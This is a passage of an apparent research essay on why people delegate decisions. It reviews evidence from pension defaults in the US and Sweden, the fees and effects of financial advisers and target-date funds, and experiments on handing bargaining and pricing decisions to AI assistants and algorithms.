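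| Inattention | They can't say what they have, and they don't react when it changes |
| Taking it as advice | They drop it on learning that nobody recommends it |
| Agreement | They pick the same option when there is no default |
| Wanting not to choose | They turn down an easy chance to choose, even when nobody recommends the default |

Madrian and Shea attribute the behavior they found to inertia and to workers taking the default as investment advice. Their evidence for the second explanation comes from workers hired before automatic enrollment, who had to sign up themselves. Those who joined the plan after the company introduced the default put more money into the default fund than those who had joined earlier. Inertia can't explain this, because these workers had to choose a fund.

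*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) directly tested several explanations for why people keep defaults. The researchers randomly assigned employees of a company in Afghanistan to save either part of their salary or nothing by default. Saving by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as adding 50 percent to whatever employees saved. After further tests, they concluded that people kept the default mostly because they put off tasks that would inconvenience them right away and because comparing savings plans takes mental effort.

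That effort is a reason not to choose, but it belongs in c, the effort of deciding, in the delegation inequality, and doesn't suggest that v, the intrinsic value of control, is negative. Employees who had saved by default were also more likely to decide to save after the study ended, so some seem to have come to agree with the default.

### Sweden's premium pension

Since 2000, Sweden has put part of nearly every worker's pension contributions into an account called the premium pension. Workers can choose from several hundred funds, and the state invests the money in a default fund for anyone who doesn't choose.

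Chicago Booth's *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More* reports that 67 percent of savers picked their own funds in 2000, when the government was urging them to and fund companies were advertising heavily. Only 18 percent of new savers picked their own in 2001, and by 2016 the figure was 1 percent.

Swedes are unlikely to have lost their desire for control within a year. The advertising faded after 2001, and the people joining had changed too. The first savers included workers of all ages, while later ones were presumably mostly young people in their first jobs, with little to invest and retirement decades away. The high figure for 2000 is also a poor measure of how many people wanted control, since some may have chosen only because the government told them to.

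Once people were in a fund, they rarely left it. Henrik Cronqvist, Richard Thaler and Frank Yu studied all 7.3 million savers from 2000 to 2016. In their summary on Oxford Law Blogs, *When Nudges Are Forever* (2018), they conclude that the effects of the original design "seem to last nearly two decades, if not forever."

A rule change in 2010 tested whether savers stayed in the default fund because they liked its investments. The new rule let the fund's manager borrow to buy more shares, which made the fund much riskier. Savers could have moved to another fund that was almost identical to the old default, but very few did. If they had stayed because they liked the original investments, more of them should have switched. Some may have trusted the manager's judgment, but many probably never heard about the change.

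The second event involved savers who had rejected the default and picked their own fund. In early 2017, journalists reported that executives at the fund company Allra had made deals that benefited themselves. The government barred new savers from Allra's funds, and the company's auditor reported it to the authorities and resigned. A month after the auditor's report, only 32 percent of those who had been in Allra's funds at the start of the year had taken their money out. Since most of these savers stayed even when they had good reason to leave, staying in a fund is poor evidence that someone never wanted to choose one.

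Inattention is common even among people who have begun to draw the pension. The Swedish Pensions Agency's report *Nyblivna pensionärers syn på risk i premiepensionen* describes a 2025 survey of 1,172 new pensioners. Asked whether their money was in the default, in funds they had chosen or in traditional insurance, 44 percent answered correctly, 24 percent answered wrongly and 32 percent didn't know. Forty-one percent had little or no interest in investing in shares and funds. Only 29 percent of those invited took the survey, and the rest were probably no better informed.

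Swedes choose more often in some other plans. In ITP 1, a workplace pension for private-sector office staff, 39 percent of members had made an active choice by July 2023, according to Collectum's *Statistik för ålderspension ITP 1* (2023). This figure covers all members, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1 percent of new savers in the premium pension. The share rises with age, from 29 percent of those born in the 1990s to about half of those born in the 1960s and 1970s. Older members have more money at stake and have had more time to choose.

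Keeping the default has also paid off. European Pensions' *Just 13% of self-select savers in Sweden's premium pension system outperform AP7* reports that only 13 percent of people who picked their own funds have beaten the default over the long term, and that average returns were lower among those who switched funds more often. A saver who knew this would have a good reason to keep the default even if she enjoyed choosing.

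### Reforming the Swedish system

Sweden has since stopped urging everyone to choose. A government inquiry proposed a new design in 2019. In *Refining the choice architecture in the Swedish Premium Pension*, the economists Barr and Diamond (2020) recommended reversing the 2000 policy of encouraging people to choose, and steering them away from decisions they were unlikely to make well. They agreed with the inquiry that the system should suit savers who want to make no decisions, savers who want a limited role, such as setting the level of risk, and savers who want to pick funds in detail.

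Swedish law now treats the default as the starting point but protects people's freedom to choose their level of risk and type of investment. A new agency selects the funds on offer, and their number has fallen. The agency's director expects this to raise average returns by about 0.5 percentage points a year once the process is complete, according to European Pensions' *Swedish premium pension overhaul lifts European index fund returns*.

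Savers have reacted differently depending on how involved they are. *Når premiepensionssystemet riksdagens mål?* (2026), the yearly evaluation by the Pensions Agency (Pensionsmyndigheten), found that 642 of 1,218 people in a broad survey had ever visited the website where savers choose funds. Of those 642, 22 percent thought it offered too many funds and 8 percent too few.

The agency also surveyed people who had just changed their funds. Among those who answered the same questions as the year before, the share who thought the range was broad enough fell from 66 percent in 2025 to 57 percent in 2026. The evaluation can't establish why, but some complained that particular funds were no longer available. When nearly every newcomer to a system takes the default, its records can easily hide a minority who care a good deal about choosing.

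### Making people choose

Active choice requires people to choose and offers no default. It can show what people who keep a default would have done if they had been made to decide.

Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a company that required new workers to say within 30 days whether they wanted to join its 401(k) plan. In 1997, the company switched to a standard procedure in which workers stayed out unless they signed up. Three months after starting work, 69 percent of the workers who had been required to choose had joined, compared with 41 percent of those hired after the switch. The later group took about 30 months to reach the savings levels that the earlier group had reached in three.

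Most of the extra savers under active choice presumably wanted to save all along, since workers hired under the standard procedure eventually did much the same without being told to decide. They had been putting off the decision until a deadline made them take it. We would expect this from inertia, but it is hard to explain as a wish to have someone else decide, because nobody was deciding for workers under the standard procedure.

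The same result suggests that some people whom employers enroll automatically would say no if asked. Thirty-one percent of the workers who had to choose had not joined after three months, while 14 percent of the automatically enrolled workers in Madrian and Shea's study were not saving. The comparison is rough because the two companies had different workers and plans.

In a model by Carroll and colleagues, forced choice works well when workers tend to procrastinate and need very different savings rates, while a default works better when their needs are similar or they know little about saving.

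For example, suppose a worker's loss is the square of the gap, in percentage points, between her savings rate and the best rate for her, and that the time and effort of making a decision are equivalent to a loss of 9. If everyone's best rate is between 5 and 7 percent, nobody loses more than 1 under a default of 6 percent, so making people choose would waste their effort. But if half need to save 1 percent and half need to save 11 percent, everyone loses 25 under the same default. They would be better off choosing, and better off still with a deadline if they are likely to procrastinate.

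This assumes that people choose well. A worker who needs to save 11 percent but doesn't realize it might pick 1 percent, and her loss would be 100 plus the effort of deciding. She would be much better off with the default. Most people are better judges of whether they can spare the money this month than of how much they will need at 80, so she might benefit from a default fund but still need to choose her own savings rate.

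### Offering people the choice not to choose

Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* that many people would rather not pick their own health or retirement plan. He thinks they want to leave the decision to an institution they trust, and that some would pay to do so. He suggests asking people whether they want to choose or to accept a default, which he calls simplified active choosing. Someone who says she wants the default has at least actively expressed that preference.

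His evidence is stronger for some decisions than for others. In the experiments he cites by Dwenger and colleagues, participants let chance decide. They may have wanted to avoid responsibility, whereas a worker who ignores a pension form may just be busy. *The Value of Choice* is closer to his proposal, because participants could accept a preselected lottery instead of choosing, and fewer than half valued having the choice. But the stakes in that lottery were much smaller than in a pension.

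Many Swedish pensioners make a similar choice with real money. When they retire, they choose to move their premium pension into traditional insurance, where the Pensions Agency invests it for them and guarantees a minimum monthly payment. This looks like a deliberate decision to give up control.

However, in the survey of new pensioners, only 18 percent of those who had traditional insurance knew that they had it. Forty-two percent thought their money was somewhere else, and 40 percent didn't know. An inquiry published by the Swedish government (Regeringen, 2026) also found that changing a form had altered savers' behavior. People who tick a box to hand over a decision may have thought about it as little as those who never return the form. Those who did think about it may have wanted the guarantee.

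Surveys show that people like some defaults and dislike others. In *Do People Like Nudges?* (2016), Sunstein reports that 80 percent of Americans in one survey supported the government encouraging employers to enroll workers in savings plans automatically, and 71 percent supported requiring large employers to do it. Only about a quarter approved of a default that would have people give money to the Red Cross unless they opted out. If people liked defaults because they disliked choosing, they should have liked the Red Cross default too. They seem to have judged each default mainly by whether they approved of its result.

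People may approve of automatic enrollment because they think others need help to save, without wanting it for themselves. But workers who have experienced it seem to like it too. In a 2007 survey for Retirement Made Simpler, an American campaign that promotes automatic enrollment, nearly all those who had stayed in their plan were glad that their employer offered it, as were about four in five of those who had opted out. Those who opted out had rejected their employer's decision, so they can't have been glad that someone else had made it for them. They may have liked being asked, or thought the policy was good for their colleagues.

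### How much is a wish for less control?

The Swedish figures for 2000 give a rough upper limit on the share of savers who wanted to avoid choosing. A third took the default while the government and the fund companies were urging them to choose. Some of them must have agreed with the default or never opened the letter, so those who firmly wanted not to choose were probably a minority. The limit is rough because the campaign may have pushed some people to choose who would rather not have. It is still a better guide than the figure for 2016, when 99 percent of new savers took the default and hardly anyone was encouraging them to do anything else.

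Even people in this minority gave up little authority, because they could pick other funds later. A default that people can't leave is a harder test. Brown, Farrell and Weisbenner (2016), in *Decision-Making Approaches and the Propensity to Default*, surveyed public university employees in Illinois, who had six months to choose a pension plan. Those who missed the deadline got a default plan, and no one could switch afterwards. Procrastinators were more likely to end up in the default plan, and those who defaulted were more likely than those who chose to say later that they wanted a different plan.

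## Paying others to manage money

Money management is probably the largest market in which people pay others to make decisions for them. *2026 Target-Date Fund Landscape* (Roy, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that target-date funds alone held $4.8 trillion at the end of 2025. Workers can end up in a default fund without thinking about it, but people who hire a financial adviser have usually delegated on purpose, because they have to find one, sign an agreement and pay.

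But a fee can buy several things at once, including knowledge, free time, peace of mind and someone to blame.

### What clients delegate and what it costs

A financial adviser usually asks about a client's income, plans and attitude to risk, then recommends a mix of investments. Some advisers need the client's approval for every trade, while others can trade without asking.

The manager of a target-date fund sets the mix of shares and bonds according to the year the saver expects to retire, and moves toward bonds as that year approaches. The saver still decides how much to put in and when to take it out. A robo-adviser uses software to do some of an adviser's work. The client fills in a questionnaire, and the software picks a portfolio and rebalances it.

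Fees look small because firms quote them as a yearly percentage. Someone who invests $100,000 for 30 years at 6 percent a year ends up with about $574,000. If an adviser takes 1 percentage point of that return each year, she ends up with about $432,000. The fee has cost her about $142,000, more than she originally invested.

The average fee for target-date funds, weighted by the money in each fund, fell from 0.55 percent in 2015 to 0.27 percent in 2025, and a few funds charge just 0.04 percent. Robo-advisers commonly charge about 0.25 percent, plus the fees of the funds they buy. Human advisers can cost far more. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, found that Canadians with an adviser paid more than 2.7 percent a year on average. The version they published in 2017 gives 2.5 percent.

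| Arrangement | Yearly cost | $100,000 after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| No fee | 0% | $574,000 |
| Vanguard target-date fund | 0.08% | $561,000 |
| Average target-date fund | 0.27% | $532,000 |
| Robo-adviser, including its funds | about 0.35% | $520,000 |
| Adviser in the example | 1% | $432,000 |
| Average Canadian adviser, including funds | 2.5% | $281,000 |

The table assumes that everyone earns 6 percent before fees, which may be unfair to advisers. Some of their clients would otherwise leave the money in a bank, where $100,000 at 2 percent interest grows to only $181,000.

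### Money doctors

*Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) builds a theory on that possibility to explain why many people pay for investment advice. The average American fund that tries to beat the market trails it by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after fees, and some studies put the shortfall at 2 points once they include the cost of advice. Clients who cared only about returns could instead buy a cheap index fund, which copies the market. Advisers themselves mostly advertise their experience and dependability rather than their past returns.

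Gennaioli and colleagues compare money managers to doctors. Many patients have little idea how to treat an illness and want a doctor they trust, even for routine advice that any other doctor would give. Many investors know little about finance and are too nervous to buy shares on their own. A manager they trust makes them less anxious about the risk.

In the model, a client splits her money between a safe account and shares. The fraction she puts in shares is

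(R − f) / (a × variance)

where R is the extra return she expects from shares, f is the manager's fee, and a is how much risk bothers her with that manager. On her own she is infinitely anxious, so she buys no shares at all.

Suppose R is 6 percentage points, the variance is 0.04 (returns typically swing by about 20 percent a year) and a is 2. She would put 75 percent of her money in shares if the manager worked for free, and 62.5 percent if the fee were 1 point. With that fee, she can expect to earn about 3.1 percent of her wealth a year more than if she kept all her money in the bank. Buying the same shares without a manager would have raised this to 3.75 percent, but she would never have bought them on her own. Hiring the manager therefore leaves her better off, even though she trails the market.

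Competition doesn't eliminate the fee, because she doesn't trust all managers equally. With two competing managers, the fee works out as

f = θ / (1 + θ) × R / 2

where θ measures how much clients' trust differs between them. If clients trust both equally, θ is 0 and so is the fee. If θ is 0.5, some clients would be up to twice as anxious with the other manager, and the fee is 1 point, as in the example. At the maximum θ of 1, managers take a quarter of the extra return. The general level of anxiety, a, doesn't appear in the formula. Managers can charge more only when clients would be more anxious with someone else.

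This motive resembles Miller's minimax hypothesis, in which people hand control to someone who can limit the danger better than they can. But a money doctor may make the client feel safer without making shares any safer, and Gennaioli and colleagues acknowledge that the client's confidence may be misplaced.

The model also predicts that managers will pander to clients' mistakes. If clients believe that technology shares will earn an extra 8 points when they will really earn 6, they will accept a fee a third higher and invest a third more. The manager's revenue then rises by 78 percent, and the manager would lose this extra revenue by correcting them. In *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent auditors to see advisers and found what the model predicts. Advisers encouraged the auditors to chase recent returns and pushed actively managed funds, even on those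 who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio.

### Does trust make people take risks?

In *Trust and Delegated Investing*, Weber, Germann and Loos tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants first played a game that showed how much money each manager returned when someone trusted them with it. They then took substantially more risk with a more trustworthy manager, even one who charged more. Returning money honestly is not evidence of skill at picking shares, so participants were probably not paying for expertise.

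Evidence from real investors points the same way but is harder to interpret. Gennaioli and colleagues cite research by John Chalmers and Jonathan Reuter on investors whose age, income and other characteristics made them likely to use an adviser. Those who used one held riskier portfolios than those who didn't. *Trust Busting* reports that after Bernard Madoff's fraud damaged trust in advisers, many investors moved money from advisers to banks, though fewer did so if their adviser also helped with financial planning. These investors may have feared theft, a more ordinary worry than the anxiety in the model.

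Clients say that advice calms them. *The case for the human element in advice* (Nath, 2023) describes a Vanguard survey of more than 1,500 people with advisers. In the survey, 24 percent had peace of mind about managing their investments themselves, compared with 80 percent with a human adviser's help. These results may be biased, because Vanguard sells advice and people who already pay for it have a reason to believe it works.

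The model's weakest assumption is that clients would take no risk alone. Gennaioli and colleagues say that clients need only take less risk alone than with a manager. But whether clients gain still depends heavily on this assumption, because someone who would otherwise have bought an index fund loses the whole fee.

### What advisers deliver

If clients pay for expertise, they often get little of it. Foerster and colleagues analyzed records from 1999 to 2012 on Canadian advisers and their clients to see whether portfolios matched clients' risk tolerance, age, income and financial knowledge. Alpha Architect's *Retail Financial Advice* (2017) gives the sample as 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients.

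Chicago Booth's *Are You Responsible for Your ‘Passive’ Investments?* reports that client characteristics and adviser preferences together explained 31 percent of the variation in how much clients held in shares, and that the adviser accounted for most of that. An adviser's own holdings were the best predictor of what they would recommend. Clients may seek out advisers who think like them, but the adviser still mattered after the researchers controlled for lasting differences between clients.

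The advisers led clients to take more risk, as the money doctors theory predicts. But the 2014 version of the study estimates that the average Canadian client paid the entire gain from this risk in fees, and so got reassurance but no extra return.

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that most advisers believed their own advice, so the desire to earn commission may not fully explain what they sell. They bought expensive funds for themselves, traded often, chased returns and held too few different investments. After fees, they trailed the market by about 3 percentage points a year, much as their clients did. They kept investing this way even after they left the industry and no longer had clients.

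In the delegation inequality, b² is the loss that arises when a delegate's goals differ from the client's. These advisers had much the same goals as their clients but were wrong about how to achieve them, so a client may be right that her adviser is honest and still lose money.

Swiss evidence is only slightly more favorable to advisers. Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues (2017) found in *The Impact of Financial Advice on Trade Performance and Behavioral Biases* that a large bank's advisers reduced some of their clients' typical mistakes but made their share trading less profitable overall. None of these studies accounts for help with taxes, wills or how much to save, which may be worth more to some clients than help with picking funds.

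Clients can be looking for expertise even when advisers don't have it. Hackethal and two colleagues found that bank customers relied more on advice when they thought they knew little, thought the adviser knew a lot, and saw less conflict of interest. This is how people should behave if they are comparing σ², the loss from their own ignorance, with b², the loss from the adviser's conflict of interest, though they may be estimating both badly. The customers who relied heavily on advice brought the bank over 20 percent more revenue.

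### An offer of free advice

A large German brokerage offered free, unbiased advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen active customers. Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012) report in *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* that only about 5 percent accepted. Those who did hardly followed the advice, and their portfolios barely improved.

The people who most needed help were the least likely to take it. *Good Financial Advice*, the researchers' summary of their study, describes those who accepted as more often male, older, wealthier and more experienced than the rest.

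This seems to count against the idea that people want expertise, since here it was free. But these customers had chosen a brokerage where they traded for themselves, and many probably enjoyed it or thought they were good at it. People who wanted a manager would have gone elsewhere. The advice would also have saved customers some research, but they would still have had to make the trades and bear most of the responsibility for them. And it came without a long relationship with an adviser that might have made them less anxious.

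The low uptake suggests that honest, free advice is not enough to make people delegate. If the brokerage had also offered to run the portfolios, it would have learned whether its customers disliked advice or just wanted someone else to act on it.

### Target-date funds and the 2006 law

With a target-date fund, savers don't have to research investments or make trades themselves. These funds have spread quickly in American workplace plans. Vanguard's *How America Saves*, a yearly report on the retirement plans the company runs, reports that 2 percent of savers had their whole account in a single target-date fund in 2005, 42 percent in 2015 and 61 percent in 2025.

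Much of that growth began with the Pension Protection Act of 2006, which encouraged employers to enroll workers automatically. A Labor Department rule that took effect in December 2007 then approved target-date funds as a default. An employer who uses an approved default is presumed not liable for how a worker's portfolio turns out, but must still choose and monitor the fund with care. Automatic enrollment is now about six times as common among Vanguard's plans as it was in 2006. Of the plans that name an approved default, 98 percent use a target-date fund.

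The rule therefore relieved employers of some responsibility. Part of the $4.8 trillion reflects employers' wish to avoid lawsuits, so that part is not evidence of what their workers wanted.

In *Target-date funds and portfolio choice in 401(k) plans*, Mitchell and Utkus (2021) separated workers who chose target-date funds from those who were placed in them by default. They studied 880 plans that added the funds to their menus between 2003 and 2015, and looked at who was using the funds a year later.

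| Workers using a target-date fund after a year | Plans that workers join themselves | Plans with automatic enrollment |
|---|---|---|
| New members | 28.4% | 78.7% |
| Existing members | 10.2% | 21.7% |

The default accounts for most of the 50-percentage-point difference between the two groups of new members. The second row fits Madrian and Shea's view that some workers take a default as advice. Existing members had to switch to the fund themselves in both kinds of plan, but they were twice as likely to do so where the employer had made it the default for new members.

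More people now seem to pick these funds. In 2025, 53 percent of savers in Vanguard's voluntary plans had their whole account in a single target-date fund, compared with 65 percent in plans with automatic enrollment. About a third of all savers who held a target-date fund were in voluntary plans. That share is only a rough measure of how many people chose one, because some workers who join a plan themselves never name a fund and get the default, while some in automatic plans would have picked the same fund anyway.

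People who pick a target-date fund themselves may want to save effort, but the label also helps them choose. A 35-year-old who sees "2055" on a fund can work out that it is meant for her without knowing what a bond is. She then leaves hundreds of later decisions to the manager.

Savers with larger accounts use target-date funds less. In 2025, 87 percent of those with under $10,000 held a single target-date fund, compared with 27 percent of those with at least $250,000. We would expect this if people delegate to save effort, because the same research is worth more to someone with a larger account. Age could also explain the difference, since people with large accounts are usually older, and many picked their investments before defaults became common.

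Savers who invest in target-date funds tend to stay in them. Only 1 percent of savers with a single target-date fund made any trade in 2025. ICI's *New Research Finds Strong Target Date Fund Retention Among Retirement Investors* (2026) reports that most savers who were entirely in target-date funds at the end of 2016 remained so throughout the six-year study. ICI, which represents fund companies, treats this as a sign of the funds' staying power. But Swedish savers were just as loyal to a fund company hit by scandal, so inertia is at least as good an explanation.

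Whatever their reasons, savers have left many investment decisions to a few firms. Five companies manage 80 percent of the money in target-date funds, and Vanguard alone manages 37 percent. Most of these savers can leave whenever they like, but until they do, the fund managers decide how much of their retirement savings to put in stocks.

### Human advisers and robo-advisers

Robo-advisers offer expertise without a human adviser. Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi (2019) studied an automated tool that recommended portfolio changes for customers of an Indian brokerage to accept if they wished. Those who signed up were similar to other customers in age and sex, but had more money invested, traded more and had earned better returns for the risk they took. Like the Germans who accepted free advice, they were not the people who most needed it.

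The gains went to those who had been investing badly. Customers who had owned fewer than five shares spread their money more widely, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Those who had owned more than ten traded more than before and did no better on average. Both groups became less prone to common mistakes, such as chasing shares that had recently risen.

In surveys by Rossi and Stephen Utkus, people with human advisers had mostly hired them for reasons other than getting the highest return, such as peace of mind. Vanguard interviewed 25 investors and 15 advisers in 2021 before surveying its clients. The clients preferred a person for empathy, feeling understood and having someone act in their interests, but preferred digital tools for simplifying their affairs.

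Maximilian Germann and Christoph Merkle tested whether people distrust software with their money in an experiment where young adults could tie their earnings to either a human fund manager or an algorithm. The participants cared about returns and had no strong preference between the two. They were no quicker to lose confidence in the algorithm than in the manager after a mistake.

The two results are compatible. Participants in the experiment never met the fund manager, so the human manager could offer them only returns. An adviser who has known a client for ten years and takes her call when the market crashes can also comfort her. If clients pay for that comfort, few will switch to an algorithm just because it earns higher returns, though more might switch to one that comforts them.

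AI chatbots bring this closer, since they can answer a worried investor's questions at any hour. But someone who asks a chatbot for advice on which fund to buy hasn't delegated the decision, because she still makes it and places the order herself. The German customers were in much the same position, and they ignored most of the advice they received.

### Firing the manager

Investors tend to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, which economists call the disposition effect. They tend to do the opposite with funds. In *Looking for Someone to Blame* (2013), an early version of an article published in 2016, Chang, Solomon and Westerfield argue that this is because selling a losing share means admitting to a bad choice, whereas investors who sell a losing fund can blame its manager.

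The data come from an American brokerage's records for 1991 to 1996. The table gives the chance that an investor sold a particular holding in a month when they sold at least one.

| Holding | Had lost value | Had gained value |
|---|---|---|
| Individual shares | 21.7% | 25.6% |
| Share funds | 32.5% | 25.9% |

Investors sold winning shares and winning funds at almost the same rate. Nearly all of the difference between shares and funds was in how investors treated losing investments. The same pattern appeared, though more weakly, among people who held both shares and funds at the same time, so it can't be explained only by cautious people buying funds and stubborn people buying shares.

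Index funds are a useful check, because their managers only copy the market and are hard to blame for a loss. Investors were about equally likely to sell losing and winning index funds. The data included few index funds, so this result is less certain.

Investors might also sell losing funds because they have learned that the manager is no good. Chang and colleagues tested this with 520 students who traded either shares or funds with imaginary money for 12 weeks. Some of the fund traders saw the words "hire" and "fire" instead of "buy" and "sell," along with links to the managers' biographies. This group was 27 percentage points less likely to sell a winning fund than a losing one, compared with 6 points for the other fund traders.

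In a second test, the website reminded some students why they had bought each investment. This made them keep more of their losing shares and sell more of their losing funds. The reminder contained no new information about any manager, and in a survey afterwards neither change made students say they had learned more about the managers' skill. Both results fit the idea that people want to avoid blaming themselves.

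This is good evidence that investors blame managers after a loss, but weaker evidence that they hire managers in order to have someone to blame. Players in Bartling and Fischbacher's game clearly delegated with blame in mind, but other players could punish them, whereas a private investor usually answers only to herself. Delegating to avoid blame is more plausible for professionals. Chang and colleagues cite a 1992 argument that company treasurers hire outside managers for the pension fund partly to reduce their own responsibility if it does badly.

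### What the fee pays for

Cheap target-date funds make it easier to tell these motives apart. A saver with $100,000 can pay about $80 a year (0.08 percent) for a diversified portfolio that someone else adjusts for decades. That provides both investment expertise and less work, so a client who pays an adviser $1,000 a year to manage the same sum must be buying something else as well or not know about these funds.

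Some of the difference pays for more help. Costa, Martino and de la Fuente report in *The emotional and time value of advice* that advice saves clients more than 100 hours a year at work. If so, the client with $100,000 pays $10 or less for each hour saved, which is a low price. A client with $1 million who pays the same percentage spends up to $100 an hour, though her finances are unlikely to take ten times as long to manage. The estimate comes from Vanguard and relies on clients' memories, so the real saving may be much smaller.

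Reassurance best explains most of the rest. It explains why clients accept fees that rise with their wealth, why advisers advertise trust, and why people stay with managers who trail the market. Ignorance of fees could explain some of the same facts, but not why laboratory investors took more risk with a trustworthy manager who openly charged more. Being able to blame a manager probably also matters to people who choose active funds. But it can't be essential, since more than half of the money in target-date funds is now in ones that track the market, where there is hardly a manager to blame.

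Most savers in target-date funds are there because the funds were the default. Those who chose them seem to have wanted expertise and less work at a low price.

Paying a fee is stronger evidence that a client doesn't value control very highly than keeping a free default is. But a nervous client may get so much relief from her adviser that she would pay even if she valued control a good deal. She can also still leave, as investors do when they sell a losing fund, even if they only move the money to another manager.

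## Experiments and surveys on handing decisions to AI

An investor who pays a human adviser to manage her money may still refuse to let software do it. She may dislike dealing with a machine or doubt that this one is any good, but she can't be refusing in order to keep the decision, since she already leaves it to the adviser. Other people turn AI down because they want to decide for themselves, and only their refusals are evidence about whether people value control for its own sake. Much of the research on AI doesn't separate these motives.

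### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Early studies were about algorithms that make predictions. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it did better than humans. This became known as algorithm aversion. In 2018, the same researchers found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its results, even slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) explains this as a desire for personal control. But adjusting a result also lets people fix an obvious error, which is useful whether or not they care about control.

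Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people were more receptive to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, according to a summary in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). This was true of forecasts of which songs would be popular. It was also true of forecasts of which couples would be attracted to each other, where the researchers had expected people to be averse to algorithms. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Some people may therefore prefer a machine's judgment to a stranger's but still prefer their own to both, perhaps because they overrate it.

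Newer reviews suggest that people do not consistently resist or favor AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average resistance to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this resistance depends on context, is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tries to explain when people are averse to AI and when they appreciate it. MIT Sloan reports that the review covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and don't think the decision needs a personal approach. All the studies in the review compared AI with humans, so they can show which of the two people would rather delegate to, but not whether people would rather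 decide for themselves.

### A bargaining game with three kinds of help

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three and let them choose between acting for themselves and using AI. Each player had chips of several colors, and each color was worth a different amount to each player, so a trade could benefit both sides. Players took turns proposing trades, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Players earned a bonus based on their gains.

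Everyone played three games, each with a different AI assistant:

- an adviser, which recommended a move that the player could accept, change or ignore
- a coach, which commented on a move that the player had already drafted
- a delegate, which made the move itself, with no chance for the player to veto it

All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On every turn, players could use the assistant or act alone. Afterwards, they said which assistant they would want in a future game, and 21 percent wanted none. Each group's gains were measured as a percentage of the most it could have gained, and the last column of the table compares this figure with the 53.7 percent that groups without AI achieved.

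| Assistant | Preferred by | Share of offers made with it | Change in group's gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 55% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | +8.4 points |

Only the delegate had a statistically significant effect, and that effect was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing three assistants. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, so their players may have differed from those in the groups with AI.

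Zhu and colleagues think the adviser and the coach failed to help because players filtered out good suggestions. People tend to propose small, even trades, such as one chip for one chip, while the AI proposed larger trades that created more value. Players changed 29 percent of the offers they requested from the adviser, and made the trade smaller more often than larger. They revised only 31 percent of their offers after hearing from the coach. When deciding whether to accept another player's offer, they stuck with their first answer 96 percent of the time. The delegate's offers went to the other players unchanged.

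However, these edits seem to have done little damage in the adviser games, according to the researchers' own figures. Accepted offers that players made with the adviser's help, including the edited ones, produced an average joint gain of 3.20, almost as much as the delegate's 3.29. The larger difference was in offers that players wrote without any help, which averaged 3.11 in delegate games and 2.68 in adviser games. These unaided offers account for nearly nine-tenths of the difference in total gains between the two kinds of game.

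Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's good offers improved the offers players made themselves. But the adviser games had about as many accepted AI offers, of similar quality, and players' own offers didn't improve. Another possible explanation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that good bargainers were more likely to play for themselves when the only alternative was a delegate.

Players gave different reasons for their preferences. One who liked the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." One who wanted no assistant wrote, "I feel I can make better decisions on my own." Some who chose the delegate wanted to put in less effort, and one wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision."

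Players may have preferred the adviser because they value control, but there are other explanations. The researchers deliberately didn't tell players that the AI was better than people at the game, so checking its moves was sensible. It is also unclear whether players who kept control lost anything by it. In delegate games, those who never used the delegate for an offer gained slightly more than those who did.

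Players also used the delegate more often than their stated preferences suggest. They let it make 49 percent of their offers, slightly less than the 55 percent they made with the adviser. Perhaps they didn't mind giving up control for one turn because they could take it back on the next.

### Giving up the right to override

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test because it involved a longer commitment. Pairs of players in Germany ran competing firms. In every round, each firm set a price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper one as long as it charged no more than 4. If both charged 4, each earned 120 points, but if one cut its price to 3, it earned 180 and the other earned nothing.

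Players could use an algorithm that had learned to keep prices high. It charged 4 if both firms had charged 4 in the previous round, dropped to 1 if the rival undercut it, and went back to 4 once both firms had charged 1. Players saw how it had performed in an earlier experiment and practiced against it, so they knew much more about its competence than Zhu and colleagues' players knew about theirs.

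One group of 100 people could let the algorithm set all their prices, but only for a whole game of many rounds. Another 100 could choose to receive its recommendations and override them whenever they liked. Averaged over five games, 53 percent adopted the binding version and 82 percent adopted the version they could override. Adoption fell in both groups as players gained experience.

The gap of 29 percentage points may reflect more than how much people value control. Even players who didn't care about control would have little reason to refuse a recommendation, because adopting one commits them to nothing. Overriding the algorithm also let players undercut a rival or try a strategy of their own.

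Being able to override the algorithm didn't help the firms. By the last game, the lower of the two firms' prices averaged about 3.1 among players with no algorithm, 2.7 where the handover was binding and 2.2 where players could override. Customers bought the same amount at any price up to 4, so lower prices meant lower combined profits for the two firms. Players kept overriding the algorithm and undercutting each other.

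About half of players accepted the binding version. They still had to click through every round, so they weren't doing it to finish sooner. They may have wanted to avoid thinking about prices, but many probably just expected to earn more.

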